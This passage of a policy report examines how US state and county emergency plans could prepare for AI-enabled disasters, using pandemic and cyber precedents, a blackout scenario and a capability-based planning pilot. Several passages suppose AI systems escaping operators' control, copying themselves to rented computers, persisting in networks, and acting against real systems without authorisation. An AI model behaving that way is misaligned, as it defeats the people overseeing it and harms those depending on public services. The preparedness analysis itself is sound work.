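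The counts differ mainly because the researchers were looking for different things. A plan can mention influenza without listing pandemics as a hazard, and can list the hazard without proposing any action on it. The 54-plan study also counted passages on bioterrorism, on the grounds that quarantine works the same way in both cases. Several of its nine items, such as masks and isolation, are things people do once an outbreak has begun. A stricter reader would probably not call those mitigation, which may be why Lawson and Tobey found actions in so few plans.

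Illinois was one of the two states with a perfect score in the 54-plan study, yet the National Center for Disaster Preparedness noted that the Illinois plan itself described its pandemic section as insufficient. The study checked whether plans contained certain items, so a perfect score shows only that planners wrote something on each subject.

The reasons states gave for doing little about pandemics are likely to come up again with AI. Alabama and Georgia considered including pandemics in their plans but decided that other hazards had higher priority. North Carolina's 2018 plan put the annual probability between 1% and 33% and called an outbreak "relatively unlikely". That range runs from roughly one pandemic a century to one every three years, which is wide enough to justify almost any decision.

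None of these reviews showed that better plans led to fewer deaths. California had one of the most complete plans, and many of its agencies followed their pandemic procedures, but the state still became a centre of infection in the winter of 2020–21. The reviews are better evidence of how much attention governments give to a hazard that their plans don't have to include. About a quarter of governments ignored pandemics, and few of the others had a project to address them.

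### Cyberattacks, climate change and dams

Hazard mitigation plans cover cyberattacks somewhat better than they covered pandemics before 2020, perhaps because governments suffer cyberattacks so often. *Cyber Threat* (State of Hawaiʻi, 2023) is the first cyber profile in that state's plan and draws on incidents since 2018. *Where Is Cybersecurity?* (Woodburn, Murray and Hughes, 2026) analysed the mitigation plans of all 50 states and the emergency plans of 45. Many of the plans refer to cybersecurity, but the coverage varies widely and often includes little on how to detect or report an attack, keep services running, and recover afterwards. Those gaps matter for AI-enabled attacks because an intruder who can come back makes recovery slower and less certain.

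Local plans also differ in how they treat cyberattacks. Wake County (2024) acknowledged that a major attack on critical infrastructure could injure or kill people or release hazardous materials, but noted that most cyber incidents damage little beyond computers. Pottawattamie County's list of sixteen hazards has no entry for cyberattacks.

*Considering Climate Change in State Hazard Mitigation Plans* (2026), from Columbia Law School's Sabin Center, reports that 48 states include climate change in their plans, a figure that dates from a 2019 review. FEMA had issued a guide in 2015 telling states to account for the effects of climate change on their hazards. Over much the same period, only 27 states listed pandemics, for which there was no such instruction.

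FEMA's instruction probably explains only part of that difference. Some states had their own reasons to plan for climate change. Climate change was also easier to add to a plan because it alters hazards that planners had already profiled. A planner who expects heavier rain can revise the flood chapter instead of writing a new one.

The 2025 edition of FEMA's guide no longer mentions climate change. If states drop the subject when they renew their plans over the next few years, that would suggest the federal instruction was a major reason they included it. The Sabin Center and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argue that FEMA still has a legal duty to make states address climate change, because the Stafford Act requires them to identify their "natural hazards, risks, and vulnerabilities". Their argument depends on climate change making natural hazards worse, so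 it would do little to support requiring a chapter on AI.

Dams are a closer precedent, since people build them and can cause them to fail. Dam failure is the only hazard that is not natural on two recent county lists, in the County of Kauaʻi's *Multi-Hazard Mitigation and Resilience Plan, 2026 Update* and Somerset County, New Jersey's *Hazard Mitigation*. FEMA requires states to address the risk from dangerous dams if they want federal grants to repair them. The two counties may have listed dam failure for another reason, such as its connection to floods. But the grant requirement shows that FEMA can make funding depend on planning for a man-made hazard without requiring every state to do that planning.

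### AI in current plans

AI is not on the hazard lists of Kauaʻi, Somerset County or Pottawattamie County, or among the optional hazards in California's 2023 plan. These are only a few plans, so another jurisdiction may well list it. Honolulu's 2025 cyber profile includes a warning about evolving technology that covers internet-connected household devices and self-driving vehicles but not AI.

In California, a large and well-staffed state, Cal OES put cyber threats and pandemics among nineteen optional "other hazards of interest" that FEMA does not review. State officials included these hazards because of state laws, accreditation standards and public interest. The assessments are more qualitative than those for natural hazards because there is less data. The state's plan, published three years after COVID-19 arrived, ranks the nineteen by an impact rating. Cyber threats are seventh and pandemics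 are tenth, below tree mortality and invasive species.

Counties may not list a hazard even if the state rates it highly. California rated urban structural fire highest of the nineteen hazards, but none of its 58 county plans identified it as a hazard of concern. Cal OES lets counties choose their own hazards, so an AI chapter in the state plan might have no local effect.

California is now choosing the hazards for its next plan. Cal OES's *State Mitigation Planning Newsletter* (2026) schedules hazard identification from May to December 2026, submission to FEMA in June 2028 and adoption that August. If the plan runs for the usual five years, hazards chosen in 2026 will shape projects until 2033. That pace is reasonable for earthquakes, but any description of what particular AI models can do would be out of date before the plan took effect. Planners would do better to describe which services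 could fail and for how long.

A plan can cover AI in two ways. The first is a separate chapter, which would attract attention but would have no past events or map to draw on and would probably receive the lowest score for probability. The second is to treat AI as planners have treated climate change, as something that makes existing hazards more likely or more severe. FEMA already tells local planners to consider how future conditions will alter the probability of events, and adds that such conditions are "more than just weather". This guidance is meant for natural hazards, but a county could apply it to its cyber profile by adding a paragraph on cheaper and faster attacks. Honolulu, whose ranking formula includes a term for climate change, could add a similar term for AI that raises the score for cyberattacks by a few points.

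The second way looks better for cyberattacks, outages and attacks with known weapons, because AI mostly changes how often these happen. It works less well for loss of control over AI, which no existing chapter covers. But the county's role in such an event might be to handle a long power cut ordered by national authorities, and a chapter on long power cuts would cover much of that.

### Which measures count as mitigation

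FEMA defines hazard mitigation as "sustained action taken to reduce or eliminate the long-term risk" to people and property. Raising a road qualifies because its effect lasts. A contract with a cybersecurity firm, an exercise or a paper list of phone numbers may be just as useful, but these prepare a county to respond, so they belong in other plans.

Backup power is the clearest example of a measure that helps with AI-enabled disasters and counts as mitigation. Sleiman and Johnston (2026) reviewed 59 local and tribal plans in *Local Hazard Mitigation Plan (LHMP) Energy Security Preliminary Assessment*, a report for the US Department of Energy, and found that installing backup power at critical facilities was the most common energy-related action. They chose the plans to cover a range of places, so their findings are not national averages. A generator at a water plant works whether a storm,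 an attacker or a government order has cut the power, but it does not help if an attacker has taken over the plant's controls.

For that, the plant needs valves and pumps that staff can work by hand. This equipment counts as mitigation in FEMA's sense, but it is of little use unless enough people know how to operate it and can keep doing so for days. Network separation, which means cutting the links between the plant's control system, its office computers and the internet, makes a break-in less likely. But an engineer who used to adjust a pump from home then has to drive to the plant, and over the years somebody will be tempted to reconnect the control system.

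A county could prepare for a biological attack by improving the ventilation in schools and other public buildings. *Content analysis of state hazard mitigation plans* suggests changing the built environment and choosing sites in advance for testing, vaccination and quarantine. These measures would help in any epidemic of an airborne disease, whether or not AI was involved.

Measures designed for storms can make an attack easier. Sleiman and Johnston mention a plan in Barry County, Michigan, to install automatic reclosers, which should shorten storm outages by restoring power on a line after a brief fault. But if the utility controls these devices remotely, an attacker who gets into its network has more switches to open. Planners who had profiled both hazards would be more likely to notice the conflict.

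All 59 plans linked at least one natural hazard to energy failures, but far fewer made the link for other hazards. King County in Washington, Kossuth County in Iowa and the city of Austin were among those that considered cyber or physical terrorist attacks. Craftsbury, Vermont, left such hazards out of its plan because "FEMA does not provide mitigation funds for man-made hazards."

The hypothetical county could justify the generator by the risk of ice storms and get protection against attacks as well. This is legitimate, since the ice storms are real, but the justification affects what the county buys. A generator meant for storms might have two days of fuel, on the assumption that a delivery will arrive on the third. After an attack on the regional grid, every hospital and water plant would be calling the same fuel supplier, so the county would need a larger tank. If FEMA would not pay for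 the difference, the county would have to.

The county also does not own most of the equipment at risk. Sleiman and Johnston found that utilities did not routinely take part in planning. Kossuth County invited its utilities, but none participated. Planners often had no clear way to track whether outside bodies carried out the actions assigned to them. Kauaʻi avoided this problem in an earlier plan by making its electricity cooperative the lead agency for energy projects. Without such an arrangement, a county can list an action like separating the control network in its plan but have no power to make it happen.

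Publishing such measures could help attackers. The laboratory where Sleiman and Johnston work used an AI-enabled web search to help collect 618 local and tribal plans, and an attacker could do the same to find weak water systems. Some governments already leave detailed infrastructure inventories out of their plans for security reasons. A county could keep the details of its controls in a restricted document and list only the project, its cost and the responsible agency in the public plan.

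## Threat assessments: from a scenario to a capability target

A hazard's rank in a mitigation plan can depend on a probability that nobody knows. Probability matters much less in the THIRA, the assessment that states and large urban areas complete for federal grants. Planners assume the disaster has happened and work from its effects, which are almost as easy to estimate for a blackout caused by an attacker using AI as for one caused by ice.

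### Three steps and a yearly review

*Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment*, a summary from Georgia's emergency management agency (GEMA), sets out the three steps as questions. What can affect the community? What impacts would it have? What capabilities should the community have as a result?

In the first step, planners pick a short list of the natural, technological and human-caused threats that would strain their capabilities most. One severe hurricane can therefore represent a dozen smaller storms. Planners consider likelihood at this stage because they don't want to spend a workshop on an event that participants find implausible. But once a scenario is on the list, no formula gives it less weight for being rare.

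In the second step, planners describe each threat's context (place, time and severity) and estimate its impacts in numbers. In the third, they turn those numbers into capability targets. FEMA divides preparedness into 32 core capabilities, which range from search and rescue to cybersecurity, and supplies standard wording for the targets. A planner mostly fills in the number of people and the timeframe. If several scenarios require the same capability, the most demanding one normally sets the target.

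Every year, each jurisdiction compares these targets with its existing capabilities in a stakeholder preparedness review. It also explains how it plans to close the gaps and reports what federal grants have achieved. The review's legal basis is a 2006 law, passed after Hurricane Katrina, that requires all 56 states and territories to report on their preparedness annually. Urban areas and tribes that take federal preparedness grants must also report.

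The requirement still stands, even though the White House has turned against all-hazards planning. In February, FEMA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) proposed to continue both assessments "without change" for about 256 jurisdictions. DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 Homeland Security Grant Program* (2026), which offered states about $1.06 billion in June, requires a THIRA every three years and a preparedness review every year, by December 31.

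### A ten-day failure of power and water

The numbers in this example are invented. A county of 500,000 people lies at the centre of an urban area that files its own THIRA. One January night, an attacker uses an AI model to break into the regional grid's control systems, and the power goes out. The water plants run on generators until the fuel runs out, and then the water stops too. Both services stay off for ten days. FEMA's *Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA) Stakeholder Preparedness Review (SPR)*, a training course page, tells planners to consider cascading effects like this one.

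The planners assume that 5% of residents will need public shelter, and the rest will stay at home or go to relatives:

500,000 × 0.05 = 25,000 people

The target is therefore to shelter 25,000 people within 48 hours and keep them sheltered for ten days. The county has 6,000 shelter places, so it needs 19,000 more.

The 5% is the weakest number in this calculation. A figure taken from past hurricanes may not apply, because people who flee a hurricane often have damaged homes, whereas these residents have intact homes without heat or water. The 6,000 places are also doubtful, because most are in schools that have lost power and water too. Suppose only 2,000 places are in buildings with a generator and stored water. The table shows the gap under each assumption.

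| Share needing shelter | People | Gap with 6,000 places | Gap with 2,000 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 5% | 25,000 | 19,000 | 23,000 |
| 10% | 50,000 | 44,000 | 48,000 |

The same scenario produces a target for drinking water. At one gallon per person per day, the county needs 500,000 gallons a day, or 100 loads in 5,000-gallon tankers. If the county can find only twelve tankers, a planner can work out how many trips each must make, and where the water would come from if the neighbouring county has none either.

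This arithmetic does not depend on the attacker having an AI model. An official who thinks the attack far-fetched could substitute an ice storm and get the same shelter target. An AI scenario is therefore often redundant. For example, if the county's hurricane scenario already calls for 40,000 shelter places, the attack does not raise that target.

The attack would matter for other targets, such as restoring water and arranging mutual aid, because the intruder may return and neighbouring counties may be victims too. An AI scenario might be the most demanding one on the list for those targets, so planners would get the most from the exercise by concentrating on them.

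### Guesswork in the numbers

Barnosky and colleagues compared THIRAs with mitigation plans in a RAND study. FEMA staff told them that many jurisdictions supply solid data, but that a significant proportion guess at the data or even manipulate it. State officials complained that adding up information about local capabilities for the whole state distorts it. The researchers also found that jurisdictions relied heavily on consultants, who may complete the form without helping officials understand their own risks.

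In the RAND sample, the average state spent more than 2,000 hours a year on the THIRA and the mitigation plan's risk assessment together. FEMA's February notice estimates 88,779 hours a year for the THIRA and preparedness review alone, or about 350 hours per jurisdiction. The two figures cover different work and different mixes of governments, but Barnosky and colleagues also thought FEMA's measures of the burden were probably flawed. Five tribal officials told them they did both assessments by themselves. Officials in that position will not welcome a new AI scenario unless somebody else drafts it.

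The results are also hard to compare. In December 2025, GAO examined the preparedness reviews of ten states that had recently suffered hurricanes, wildfires or floods. The states reported that they could meet from 12% to 90% of their response targets, depending on the state. Each state sets its own targets, so a state at 12% may have set more ambitious ones than a state at 90%. In the county example, planners would shrink the gap by 15,000 places if they lowered their assumption from 5% to 2%, even if they added no capacity.

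Outsiders can rarely check such choices. The San Francisco Bay Area's THIRA and preparedness review are "For Official Use Only", according to Bay Area UASI's *Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA) and Stakeholder Preparedness Review*, and only government agencies in the region may ask to see them. The restriction is reasonable because a list of unmet targets would reveal the region's weaknesses. But an outside AI specialist cannot tell whether the Bay Area, where several leading AI companies have their offices, has considered an AI scenario or whether the scenario makes sense.

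### Cybersecurity, a weakness since 2012

FEMA combines the answers in its National Preparedness Reports, where cybersecurity has been a weak area from the start. It was the lowest-rated of 31 capabilities in the 2012 report (Security Magazine, 2012). The 2018 report listed it among five persistent problems, along with housing and economic recovery (Security Magazine). In 2023, communities still considered cyber threats among the most likely and most stressing hazards (WaterISAC, *FEMA National Preparedness Report Highlights Cyber Threats, Lack of Building Code Adoption*, 2023).

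FEMA's *2024 National Preparedness Report* (2024) gives a slightly different result for 2023, when earthquakes and hurricanes took the top two places among threats that stressed communities' capabilities most. Cyberattacks had ranked first from 2020 to 2022, and communities had consistently named them as their most likely threat since 2019. Governments may have become better at dealing with cyberattacks, or they may have written harsher earthquake scenarios in 2023. FEMA still chose cybersecurity as one of the report's four areas of concern.

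The long record shows that a state can measure a weakness for years without fixing it. This may be partly because counties need stronger cyber defenses as attackers' tools improve. A county that buys 1,000 cots will still be closer to its shelter target in five years, but one that brings its network up to this year's standard may be less secure next year. The data in the 2024 report end in December 2023, long before GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest test network in every run, so a county with the same self-assessment today would face much stronger attackers.

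FEMA's report warns that AI lets determined adversaries "strike harder and with less warning" and could make it easier for people without training to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But this warning is general and includes no number that a planner could use in a capability target.

Mass care, which includes shelter, food and water, was among the three capabilities furthest from their targets in 2023, while operational communications was among the closest. In the ten-day blackout, people would need a lot of mass care. The attack on the grid could also leave communications weaker than states believe, if the planners who rated them assumed working networks.

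### No federal baseline for AI

For natural hazards, a county can start from FEMA's National Risk Index, which gives every community a disaster risk level. GAO's *Disaster Risk* called for improvements to the index in September 2026, but even a flawed estimate gives planners something to correct. States have no equivalent index for AI risks.

In October 2023, President Biden gave the federal agencies responsible for sectors such as water, energy and health 90 days to assess the risks that AI posed to those sectors. They were to consider attacks carried out with AI, attacks on AI systems, and AI systems that fail because of poor design. GAO reviewed all 17 assessments against six basic steps in December 2024 and found that none had fully completed all six.

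Every assessment identified how the sector used AI, and sixteen fully identified measures to reduce the risks. But only one gave the likelihood of the risks it described, and none measured the level of risk, which requires both likelihood and impact. Without a level of risk, the agencies could not fully match their measures to the dangers. They blamed these gaps on the short deadline, among other things, and GAO also blamed incomplete guidance from the Department of Homeland Security. The department agreed to improve the guidance, but President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the month the next assessments were due.

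The missing likelihoods would be a bigger problem for a mitigation plan than for a THIRA, which mainly needs impacts. Most of the 17 assessments described impacts, so they might have helped a state planner who could obtain them. GAO would not even name the sectors behind particular findings because the information was potentially sensitive.

A state that wants an AI scenario currently has to write its own, as California may do once Cal OES has analysed the risks of AI to the state's infrastructure. The National Risk Register could eventually fill this gap. Under President Trump's March 2025 executive order, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, the register is to guide state investments and the federal budget, and to be revised at least every four years. An estimate of what AI can do could be out of date well before the next revision.

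### How the choice of scenarios skews the result

Since targets come from scenarios, whoever chooses the scenarios largely determines what a government prepares for. In the 2000s, for example, the Department of Homeland Security derived a national list of target capabilities from fifteen National Planning Scenarios. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve terrorism scenarios among the fifteen, alongside an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. This emphasis would have seemed reasonable to most people in Washington after September 11, but it tilted the list towards the capabilities that terrorist attacks require. The scenarios then stayed the same for years while the threats changed.

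Planners have a similar incentive today. They complete THIRAs partly to qualify for the Homeland Security Grant Program, and every project that its state and urban programmes fund must have a clear connection to terrorism. A terrorist's use of an AI model meets that requirement, but an AI system accidentally escaping its operators' control or a botched software update does not obviously do so. A planner with room for one more scenario will probably choose the one that might bring in money.

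Britain's experience before COVID-19 shows that choosing the right type of disaster to plan for isn't enough. An influenza pandemic topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that the government's preparations did not anticipate a disease that people could spread without having symptoms. A plan that relies on sick people staying at home will fail against such a disease, even if it is well funded.

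An AI scenario could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a state writes one in which criminals use AI to encrypt a hospital's records and demand a ransom. The state would probably buy better backups and hire a recovery firm, which are both sensible measures. It could then report that it had planned for AI, but those measures would do little for a county whose power national authorities had cut to stop a runaway AI system.

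### Planning by capability

Capability-based planning is the usual remedy. Planners consider a wide range of possible futures and look for capabilities that would help in many of them, instead of preparing for the one they think is most likely. Mengesha and colleagues trace the approach to US defence planning, bank supervision and Dutch flood control, where officials could not agree on probabilities but still had to decide what to build.

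Setting capability targets suits AI because people can often agree on what a response would require even when they disagree about whether they will need it. For example, officials can ask who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers, which agency would take charge, and who could order the computers shut down, without first settling how likely this is.

Planners who complete a THIRA already work from scenarios to capabilities, which is half of capability-based planning. However, they usually choose a few scenarios informally and take the most demanding target from each. Capability-based planning adds a deliberately varied set of scenarios and a way to see which capabilities recur across them.

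Planners still have to consider probability when they choose between AI and ordinary hazards, since a state with enough money for only one project must choose between a generator and a flood wall. Leaving probability out matters less when they compare one AI scenario with another, because nobody has good probabilities for any of them.

### The August 2026 pilot

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on AI in a small pilot. They covered four types of crisis: loss of control, biological attacks with AI, cyberattacks with AI, and concentration of power, in which AI helps a few people dominate everyone else.

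The team began by choosing three features for each type of crisis, each with two possible values. For cyberattacks, the features were whether somebody intends the harm, whether few or many actors have the AI capability, and whether the AI acts by itself or a person approves each important action. This gave eight combinations for each type of crisis, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each one. If several fitted, it took the most severe. The finished collection had 28 or 29 scenarios (the paper gives both numbers).

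This procedure forces planners to write scenarios they would otherwise miss. One of the eight cyber combinations is unintended harm from a widely available AI system that acts by itself, which a committee of terrorism specialists would be unlikely to think of first. Planners still have to use judgement to choose the axes, but everybody can see that choice and argue with it.

The team then listed 65 government capabilities. Each pairs an action with something to act on, such as cutting off the deployment of a model. For every scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates, and gives two scores from 1 to 3:

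- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it?
- Effectiveness: from negligible (1) to changing the course of the crisis (3).
- Externalities: the harm that the action itself does, from low (1) to severe (3).

Raters also score the scenario's severity from 1 to 3, where 3 means a threat to human survival. A government then chooses a decision rule and counts the scenarios in which a capability satisfies it, rather than adding the scores together. The table applies five of the paper's rules to two invented ratings in a scenario of severity 3. A crisis team scores 2 for effectiveness and 1 for externalities, and is not essential to the response. Cutting off a model scores 3 for effectiveness and 2 for externalities, and nothing else could replace it.

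| Decision rule | What the capability needs | Crisis team | Cutting off a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regret | Applicable, effectiveness at least 2, externalities at most 2 | Counts | Counts |
| Decisive only | Effectiveness 3, externalities at most 2 | Does not count | Counts |
| Do no harm | Effectiveness at least 2, externalities 1 | Counts | Does not count |
| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness at least 2 | Does not count | Counts |
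| Worst case | Necessary, effectiveness at least 2, severity 3 | Does not count | Counts |

The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of the rules. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive capabilities, under which mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and cutting off a model's deployment qualified in 32%. Coordination seems to help a little in almost every scenario but is rarely decisive by itself. If a larger study found the same, governments could start improving coordination before agreeing on a strategy for the rest.

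In some loss-of-control scenarios, the raters judged as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities both useful and irreplaceable. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with 11 of those 12 might effectively have nothing, because the whole response would fail without the last one. The raters judged few capabilities irreplaceable in biological scenarios.

The gap between what a scenario required and what a government could improvise was also largest for loss of control, at 62%, compared with 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. The paper attributes the difference to existing health and cyber agencies, which can take on part of the work. A county would find a similar pattern in its own plans, which have annexes for epidemics and cyberattacks but none for a runaway AI system.

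These numbers are uncertain because each judgement is based on at most two ratings, all made by the research team itself. A rater who believes that loss of control is extremely hard to stop will tend to mark every capability as necessary, so the figure of 12, the highest for any scenario, may reflect that belief as much as the scenarios. On the other hand, the team left 52 capabilities unrated, and some of those could also prove necessary. Mengesha and colleagues treat the results as illustrations of the method, which seems right.

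Even with more raters, the ranking would depend on how many scenarios of each kind the team included, because every scenario counts equally regardless of its probability. Five more scenarios about loss of control would have raised the ranking of capabilities for containing AI, just as twelve terrorism scenarios once raised that of counterterrorism capabilities. The method also leaves out what each capability would cost and when a government should start paying for it. It assumes a generically competent national government, and many states and counties would fall short of that in at least some respects.

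### Britain's two assessments

Britain now ranks risks and tests capabilities in separate exercises. The public National Risk Register ranks threats by likelihood and impact. It is based on a National Security Risk Assessment that, according to Mengesha and colleagues, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with a likelihood below one in 100,000 years. The register treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-running pressure that makes other problems worse, rather than a sudden event. A British planner who used only the register would therefore find no sudden AI crisis in it to prepare for.

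The National Capabilities Assessment examines whether the British government could respond to a crisis. In 2026 it covered all 23 of Britain's national response capabilities and, for the first time, included a red team, a group whose job is to challenge the findings. Mengesha and colleagues regard it as the only existing way for Britain to prepare for an acute AI crisis, though no department is responsible for working out what such a crisis would require.

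Together, a mitigation plan and a THIRA do for an American state much of what the British assessment did. The main difference is that states and urban areas rate themselves and FEMA compiles the results, whereas the British assessment had a red team assigned to find fault with it. Given what FEMA staff told RAND about guesswork, it would be useful for states to copy the red team. Two states could do this at little cost by lending each other a few planners for a week. An outsider might be quicker to ask, for example, whether the shelters in the ten-day blackout scenario have water.

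### What a state could use

A state can easily use declared axes too, but it should choose its own. One of the pilot's axes for loss of control is whether an AI has improved its own abilities, which makes little difference to someone running a shelter. A state could instead ask whether the disaster hits one place or many, whether somebody is attacking, and whether a repaired service stays repaired. These three questions also give eight combinations. An ordinary ice storm is an example of one, a faulty software update that shuts down utilities everywhere until they reverse it is an example of another, and an AI system that keeps returning to networks across the country is an example of a third.

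The list of capabilities would need more changes. Many of the pilot's 65 capabilities, including international action and the power to cut off models, belong to national governments or AI companies. Mengesha and colleagues note that computing power is easier to cut off where the computers are, so a state with large data centres might be able to help, but its governor would need the legal authority. States could mostly use the core capabilities from their THIRAs. With ten of those and eight scenarios, a small group would have 80 pairs to rate and could finish in a few days. The pilot's full matrix would have required more than 1,800 ratings.

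The finding about 12 of 13 capabilities means something different for a state, because other organizations would control most of the twelve. A governor can't make sure that a federal agency detects a runaway AI system or that a company shuts it down. State planners can list the outside actions they are relying on and work out what they would do if one didn't happen. For example, if the plan assumes that federal experts will identify the cause of a blackout within two days, the state could set its fuel and water targets as if they will need ten.

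Governments could carry out two of the paper's proposals without any ratings. They could decide in advance which office leads in each type of crisis, and check which contacts they already have at AI companies, software vendors and other governments. Both require few resources, so the pilot's weak evidence is probably enough to justify them.

For larger purchases, a state would need the THIRA as well. The pilot's method can show that emergency water is useful in seven scenarios out of eight, but it can't show how many tankers to buy. A THIRA can, if somebody supplies a scenario with numbers. Planners could combine the two methods by first using a broad set of scenarios to find the capabilities that recur, then using the most demanding scenario to set targets for them.

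The state would also have to keep the scenarios up to date. Mengesha and colleagues recommend revising them whenever agreed warning signs appear, so that they don't become outdated as the National Planning Scenarios did. FEMA requires a new THIRA only every three years, but the preparedness review is annual, and a state could use it to check whether the past year's AI models have invalidated any of its assumptions.

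## Emergency operations plans: a new annex or the existing ones

A capability target sets the number of shelter places a county needs. The emergency operations plan specifies who opens the shelters, on whose order, and whom to call if the first choice doesn't work. Planners who expect AI-enabled disasters have to decide whether to write a new annex for them, as many states have done for cyberattacks, or rely on the existing ones.

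### How a plan fits together

FEMA's *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021), usually called CPG 101, describes a base plan with annexes attached. Planners write the base plan mainly for the mayor or governor and the heads of agencies. It opens with a signed statement that gives the plan official status, then summarises the hazards, assigns tasks and names the people who can activate the plan. It also lists planning assumptions, which are things planners must treat as true in order to plan, such as that the state can send help within a day. If an assumption turns out to be false, responders know which part of the plan to change.

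A functional annex covers one job, such as communications or mass care, in any disaster. A hazard annex adds what is different about one hazard, and FEMA tells planners not to repeat in it anything a functional annex already covers. In FEMA's example, the mutual aid annex covers how to get help from neighbouring jurisdictions, and the pandemic annex adds that they may have none to spare. An AI annex would therefore need to contain something that responders would do differently because of the AI.

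FEMA suggests four parts for a hazard annex. The first covers policies, meaning the legal authorities and special declarations that apply. The second describes the situation, including what to do if the assumptions fail. The third sets out the concept of operations, or how the response should unfold, and the fourth lists each agency's responsibilities. FEMA does not require this format, though some states prescribe one for their local governments. Planners can add an annex for any hazard their own analysis has identified. That analysis is often part of the mitigation plan, so a county that left AI out of that plan will find a new annex harder to justify.

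The *Emergency Management 101 Toolkit* (Bernal, Chamorro and colleagues, 2026) describes several jobs that start at once when a small town activates its plan. Responders at the scene choose an incident commander, or form a unified command if several agencies share the lead. Other staff open the emergency operations centre, a room or video call where they collect information and send out people and equipment. They check which essential services have failed and ask neighbouring towns for help under mutual aid agreements that already settle liability and payment. A public information officer sends warnings through several channels, and everyone logs what they do, partly so that the town can claim reimbursement later.

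Staff can do all of this without knowing the cause. For example, a town manager can open the operations centre when the taps run dry and find out why afterwards.

### How cyberattacks got their annexes

States first treated cyberattacks as a problem for the information technology (IT) department. Chief information officers wrote incident response plans to protect the state's data. In 2012, hackers stole nearly 4 million tax records from South Carolina's revenue department, and the theft cost the state at least $18 million. But the IT office could handle most of the response to a data breach itself.

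Responding to attacks on physical services required more agencies. The National Governors Association's *State Cyber Disruption Response Plans* (2019) describes a second kind of plan, which combines technical repairs with ordinary emergency work. The federal National Cyber Incident Response Plan also called for states to add a cyber annex to their emergency plans, but did not require or fund one.

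The association found 15 states with public plans of the second kind. Nine wrote theirs as an annex to the emergency operations plan, two as an appendix, and two as a stand-alone plan. Maryland spread the material through an existing plan, and Massachusetts gave cyberattacks their own support function, alongside those for jobs such as transport. The IT agency led the response in six states, the emergency management or homeland security agency led in three, and the two shared the lead in the other six.

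States also differ in how they decide when to act. Connecticut has five severity levels, each with rules for moving up or down and for who must notify whom. In Wisconsin, the administrator of the state's IT division can raise the threat level as far as 2. Raising it further is up to the adjutant general, who commands the state's National Guard. Maine has three levels, "minor", "major" and "disaster", and activates its plan at either of the last two. Washington has no scale and starts coordinating when it opens the state operations centre in response to a request for help. Oregon's triggers for full activation include an alert at a nuclear plant or a university research reactor, presumably because planners copied them from a general list.

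In 2018, ransomware infected 150 servers and 2,000 computers at Colorado's transportation department. The National Governors Association draws several lessons from the state's after-action report. The cyber team needed people trained in the incident command system, the standard way American responders organise themselves, and having them might have reduced friction. The continuity plans, which are meant to keep offices running, did not cover the problems a cyberattack would cause. The National Guard helped a great deal, and Colorado concluded that it should arrange such help in advance. It also wanted its response plan to specify what would trigger each action. Most of these lessons are about agencies working together, so a state could apply them to an AI incident without knowing much about AI.

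The National Governors Association's *Memo on State Cybersecurity Response Plans* compared 32 plans from 26 states. Seventeen dealt with data incidents, thirteen dealt with disruption to infrastructure, and two were documents for preparing a plan. Plans that were annexes to the emergency plan, or that dealt with disruption, tended to name more supporting agencies than those written as IT policy. The additional agencies included state police, the National Guard and fusion centres, where police and other agencies share intelligence.

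The memo does not explain the difference. An IT office writing a policy for its own networks probably lists the people it can instruct, whereas an emergency planner has to ask who will run the water plant. Responding to a stolen database also involves fewer agencies than responding to a failed power grid. For either reason, an AI plan that a state keeps as a technology policy is likely to leave out the people who would deal with the physical damage.

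Virginia and Michigan offer models for sharing the lead. Virginia has three lead agencies. The IT agency manages the technical response, while emergency management and the state police coordinate the rest. Michigan puts the agencies involved in one Cyber Disruption Response Team, with the IT agency as chair and emergency management as vice chair.

States did much of their cyber planning before detailed federal guidance existed. CPG 101 gives the cyber annex a single paragraph. *Planning Considerations for Cyber Incidents* (2023), a full guide from FEMA and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, appeared four years after the governors' association had counted 15 state plans. FEMA (2023) announced it as the "first-ever" guidance of its kind for emergency managers. A state that wants an AI annex may also have to write it before detailed federal guidance exists.

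### Pandemic plans in 2020

Most states had a pandemic plan when COVID-19 arrived, usually led by the health department and written for influenza. For influenza, planners could rely on stockpiled antiviral drugs and on manufacturers who already made a new vaccine every year. At first, COVID-19 had no proven drug or vaccine. Governors ordered whole states to stay at home, which went further than the measures in most influenza plans.

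Responsibility for the response also shifted. Federal plans had assigned the lead to the Department of Health and Human Services, but in March 2020 the White House put FEMA in charge of coordinating it. In many states, health departments also began sharing decisions with the governor's office, emergency managers and the National Guard as the work expanded from tracing infections to finding masks and running testing sites.

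During California's bad winter, officials who followed their plans did not always get good results. Their procedures may still have helped, since nobody knows how the winter would have gone without them.

CPG 101 came out in September 2021, and its advice on pandemic annexes presumably reflects the first eighteen months of COVID-19. FEMA distinguishes a pandemic from other biological incidents by its effects on supply chains, the limits on people's movements and the longer response, and these points hold for any virus. An AI annex written around one company's model, or one way of losing control of AI, could fail as the influenza plans did. Planners should also expect the lead agency to change, and could decide in advance what would prompt a handover.

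### The case for an AI annex

The best reason for an annex is that nobody has settled who would be in charge of the response. After AI agents acted against real computer systems without authorisation in 2026, state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and a House subcommittee asked for a briefing, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). Emergency agencies had no role in those cases because nobody needed shelter or water. If a similar incident stopped a water plant, the IT agency, the state police and the emergency management agency could each reasonably expect another to lead.

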